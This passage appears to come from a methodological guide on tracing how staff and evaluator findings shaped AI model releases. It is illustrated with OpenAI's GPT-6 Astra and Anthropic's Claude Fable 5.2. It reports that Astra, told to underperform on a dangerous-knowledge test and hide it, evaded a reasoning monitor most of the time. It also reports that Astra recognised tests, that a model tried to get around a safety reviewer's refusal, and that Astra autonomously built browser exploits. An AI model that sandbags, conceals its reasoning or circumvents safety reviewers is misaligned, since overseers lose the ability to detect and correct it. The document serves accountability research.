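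2. Find who produced the evidence for each decision.
3. Compare the version they tested with the version the company released.
4. Look for changes in scope (who may use the model, and for what), safeguards or timing.
5. For each change, look for a document or witness linking it to something staff found.
6. Grade the link as shown, probable or unknown.

A link between a staff finding and a change to the release is shown if a document from the time, or a witness who was there, says the finding led to the change. A company's own statement can count, though it deserves less trust when it flatters the company. A link is probable if the people deciding had the finding before they acted, the change addresses the problem staff found, and no other explanation fits as well. Any other link is unknown, though staff may still have had influence.

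It helps to assess the influence of staff separately from the influence of test results. Companies often announce that test results made them delay a model, without saying who ran the tests or who pressed for the delay. We then know that the results affected the decision, but we don't know whose judgement shaped it.

By these grades, the link between reports from US government testers and OpenAI's fixes to ChatGPT Agent counts as shown. Apollo Research's effect on the release of Claude Opus 4 counts as unknown, because Anthropic's own staff had already found the same fault.

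People using this procedure have access to different evidence. A director can ask for drafts of the Capabilities Report and the Safety Advisory Group's written recommendation. The European Union's AI Office receives a report on each covered model from companies that signed the Code of Practice. That report must describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders' input informed the decision. A journalist can ask outside testers which version they had and for how long. A researcher may have only public pages, and should save copies on launch day.

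### Reading a system card as evidence

Evaluators and outside testers supply the findings for a system card, and other staff turn these into a single account. At OpenAI, David Robinson reportedly wrote the safety reports for 12 launches before quitting in 2026. Robinson's role suggests that one editor can have a lot of influence over what the public learns, but system cards seldom identify their editors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about a hundred figures but names none of the staff who ran the tests or approved the launch.

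Cards also tend to leave out disagreements, options the company rejected, and how much time evaluators had. A card that mentions no dissent is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed.

Cards report bad news more often than dissent. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When evaluators told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch such behaviour. Publication of this result shows that an unwelcome finding survived the editing, but not that it changed anything about the release.

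Redactions are easier to judge by the kind of fact that is missing. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the card as a public summary of its internal Safeguards Report that leaves out details that might help attackers. That justifies withholding how an exploit works, but not when the advisory group met or how many members objected. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents it covers, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator with legal powers may be able to obtain the redacted parts.

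Companies also revise cards after publishing them. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview the next day, removing a quotation from a different model and updating the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research. OpenAI changed the Astra card more substantially. Six days after the release, it added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere. It also removed a chart to reduce confusion. OpenAI's launch-day summary reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol but, unlike the card, does not mention the limits of that evidence.

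The added warnings came too late to influence the launch, and OpenAI has not said who asked for them. The request might have come from an evaluator who lost an argument before the launch, or from an outside reader who complained afterwards. On 22 September OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores because staff had set up the tests wrongly. If executives looked at the health scores before approving the launch, they probably saw the incorrect ones.

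### Late and missing cards

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, which is what Google calls a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that Google had tested the model's safety. About three weeks later, Google published a card that critics said had too little detail. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model.

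Neither case shows that the company skipped its tests, and the executives may have had full reports. But somebody classified one model as experimental and the other as less than frontier, which left outsiders with less to read. A late card may have an innocent cause, such as an outside tester who needs another week to check a paragraph. Even so, publishing late prevents outsiders from examining the evidence while people are deciding whether to use the model, and it gives the company time to adjust its explanation to the public's reaction.

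Practice has since become stricter. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, and calling a public release experimental would probably not exempt it. OpenAI published the Astra card on the day of the release. A missing card is now better evidence that something has gone wrong than it was in 2025, although the problem may only be with the paperwork.

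### Tracing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, four weeks after finding that it might have Critical hacking ability. The table grades the link between the evidence and each change. Most of the links rest on OpenAI's own statements, and none of the individuals responsible is known.

| Date in 2026 | Staff role visible | What changed | Link from evidence to change | What remains unknown |
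|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Security and research staff | Two-week pause in some training, including some for Astra | Shown | Exact dates; who ordered the pause |
| 6–7 August | Evaluators and unnamed experts | Work on Astra stopped where it fell short of new security rules | Shown | Who drew the conclusion; whether anyone disagreed |
| 18–28 August | Safety, security and research teams | Largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August | Shown | Who set the conditions and judged that staff had met them |
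| 1 September | In-house experts on software flaws | Critical rating; narrower access to advanced hacking functions | Shown for access; probable for the experts' part in the rating | Original launch date; options OpenAI rejected |
| 3 September | Safety Advisory Group; authors of the Safeguards Report | Staged release; monitoring of customers' agents | Shown for monitoring; unknown for the staging | What the group recommended, and on what conditions |

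The two-week pause in training is the easiest step to misread. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and the early findings about Astra as background to the pause, so a reader could credit Astra's evaluators with stopping the training. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI linked the pause only to the attack. The timing seems to favour the September account. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and a two-week pause starting then would have ended around 3 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. But OpenAI has not published the dates of the pause, and it might have begun later.

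Lower-level staff probably made many decisions in those weeks. OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume. It has not published those decisions. According to eWeek, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, discussed the changes with reporters in August. This suggests that research leaders were closely involved, but Pachocki and Glaese may not have proposed the changes themselves.

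### From test result to announcement

Astra's evaluators appear to have had a quick effect in August. According to OpenAI, the tests behind the 7 August announcement took place over the previous few days. The announcement came within a day of the company reaching its conclusion. By contrast, the warnings before the Hugging Face attack did not reach the responsible leaders in time.

OpenAI's rules help explain the speed. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the Preparedness Framework already required the company to slow Astra's development. Once evaluators could not rule out Critical ability, they did not have to persuade executives from scratch that the result called for a response. Someone still had to judge whether the evidence was strong enough to rule it out, and OpenAI has not said who did.

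Even the date is slightly uncertain. The wording of the August announcement puts the conclusion on 6 August, while OpenAI's post of 18 August puts it on 7 August. This could be a slip, or evaluators may have reached the conclusion one evening and the advisory group or the leaders may have adopted it the next day. A director could check the two records in minutes and learn who adopted the test result as the company's position.

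Relying on dates can lead to wrong conclusions about what affected a release. Astra came out six days after the training run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI had held back that run because it was for future versions of Astra. The safety and security conditions for restarting it may have had no effect on when customers got the current version.

### Who supplied the evidence for the Critical rating

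The rating depended on whether Astra could break into well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's own experts asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences ordinary users have, and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

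The strength of the evidence depended heavily on that check. If the experts had stopped after 29 hours, a sceptical reviewer could reasonably have said that the browser was not fully defended. Executives might also have heard that Astra had broken a hardened browser before anyone had shown it, if the experts had never examined the version.

OpenAI's experts probably did more to bring about the Critical rating than Irregular, an outside security company. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The experts' larger role is an inference, because OpenAI says only that it considered the evidence together.

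The evaluators also had to decide which scores to trust. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it may have learned about some of those flaws during training. Staff built a new version using flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, and Astra's score fell to 31.5%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, scored 5.5%. From the public test alone, executives could have ranked Astra correctly but would have had a poor idea of how reliably it could attack something new.

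### What changed for customers

OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It attributes the limit to the model's abilities, which links the decision to the evaluators' findings. It is unknown who designed the limit or whether staff had asked for something stricter. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. A programme giving vetted organisations special access could therefore appeal to sales staff as well as safety staff.

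Ordinary customers also had to wait a little. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to start with a limited set of organisations and reach paying users "over the coming days". According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the phased rollout was meant to give businesses time to address vulnerabilities. A few days is not long to fix vulnerabilities, and companies also stagger launches to avoid overloading their computers. Without a document from the people who planned the schedule, we can't tell how much safety influenced it.

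Monitoring is the clearest example of staff experience affecting a safeguard. OpenAI says that using Astra internally shaped the protections it launched for customers, including a system that reads an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the agent. The system is based on one that OpenAI already used on its own staff's work. This supports the conclusion that internal use shaped a safeguard, but it doesn't show whether employees who used the model, security staff or monitoring researchers argued for the system.

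OpenAI's evaluators had also found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's. OpenAI released the model anyway because other tests suggested that it was less likely to misbehave in the first place, which means somebody weighed those results against each other. The company promises not to let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit, but it does not publish the limit or say whether any of its monitoring researchers thought Astra had already crossed it.

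It is also hard to say how long these concerns delayed the launch. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release but has never given the original launch date. The 28 days between the August finding and the release don't measure the delay, because Astra might have needed most of that time anyway.

### Which Astra did the testers see?

Apollo had three days with what OpenAI calls a near-final, representative version, and on two of those days it also had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but because the model often recognised that it was being tested and time was short, Apollo did not consider the results substantial evidence that the model was safe or unsafe. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, used pre-release checkpoints, including one that rarely refused requests. Britain's AI Security Institute said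 that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on monitoring.

OpenAI's evaluators built at least two of their own alignment tests after Astra finished training, so those results probably describe a model close to the released one. For most of the other tests, the card gives neither a date nor a way to identify the checkpoint. An investigator would need both to tell whether staff reran a test with worrying results after the last change to the model.

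The tests can change too. In the original card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal 5% of the time. In the figures OpenAI added on 22 September, the rate was 7.3%. OpenAI had slightly updated the test in between, so the higher rate isn't evidence that the model had become worse.

### How much the approval sentence proves

OpenAI describes the formal approval of Astra in one sentence, stating that the internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation" and the leaders' decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The sentence shows that the report existed and that the group made a recommendation, as the company's framework requires. It doesn't establish whether the group asked for changes, whether the leaders accepted all of them, or whether the vote was close.

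OpenAI later used almost the same sentence for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and again for dots, a product that runs Astra as an always-on agent. Because the sentence fits three different launches, we can learn little from it about any one of them. For Sol and Luna, OpenAI adds that the advisory group had enough evidence to recommend treating both as below Critical. This is more informative because it connects a named staff body with a specific judgement. For Astra's more important rating, OpenAI writes "we determined", which doesn't identify who made the judgement.

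### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, along with a Mythos version that organisations must apply to use, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The scope of this release is therefore as visible as Astra's was.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card includes a report by METR on the model's abilities and an assessment of alignment risk written as an update to an earlier one. Anyone tracing the decision also has to read the earlier assessment, since an update may not explain judgements that haven't changed.

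Anthropic's record shows more than OpenAI's about who was answerable for the decision. Its policy makes the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approval, whereas OpenAI says that "leadership" approved Astra. But this information comes from Anthropic's rules and covers only formal authority. The best way to find out which staff influenced the two approvers would be to compare the internal criticism that Anthropic collects on its risk reports with the drafts from before and after.

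Here too, the dates alone are not enough to tell whether METR influenced the release. Fable 5.2 came out four days after METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, and one day before Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. METR may have forced a last-minute change to the release, Anthropic may have ignored METR, or Anthropic may have scheduled the launch weeks earlier.

### Common errors

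An organisation chart shows who was supposed to take part. OpenAI's preparedness team may have produced the Critical rating, since measuring such dangers was its job, but it is disputed whether the team still existed in August, so even the chart is uncertain for the relevant weeks. OpenAI describes the people who tested the browser only as internal experts, who may have belonged to that team, to security or to a research group.

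A delay that follows a warning is weak evidence that the warning caused it, because both are common. Suppose staff raise a serious concern before half of a company's releases, and 40% of its releases slip for unrelated reasons. If the two are independent, 20% of releases will have both a warning and a delay, even if no executive ever reads a warning. An investigator who relied on timing alone would wrongly credit the safety staff with all of those delays. A change to the specific thing staff complained about is stronger evidence, especially if a draft from before the complaint lacks that change.

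Counting only public disputes creates a different distortion, because staff who get their way have little reason to call a reporter. Suppose staff win 60 of 100 disputes and lose 40, and that 5% of the wins and half of the losses become public. Outsiders would hear about three wins and 20 losses, and would think staff win 13% of the time instead of 60%.

Company announcements can bias the count in the other direction. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Astra may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. We know about the delay because OpenAI announced it, and a company has more reason to publicise a delay that makes it look careful than a decision to overrule its evaluators. A researcher can reduce both biases by choosing the releases first, for example every major model from one company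 in a year, and then asking the same questions about each, including the launches that nobody complained about.
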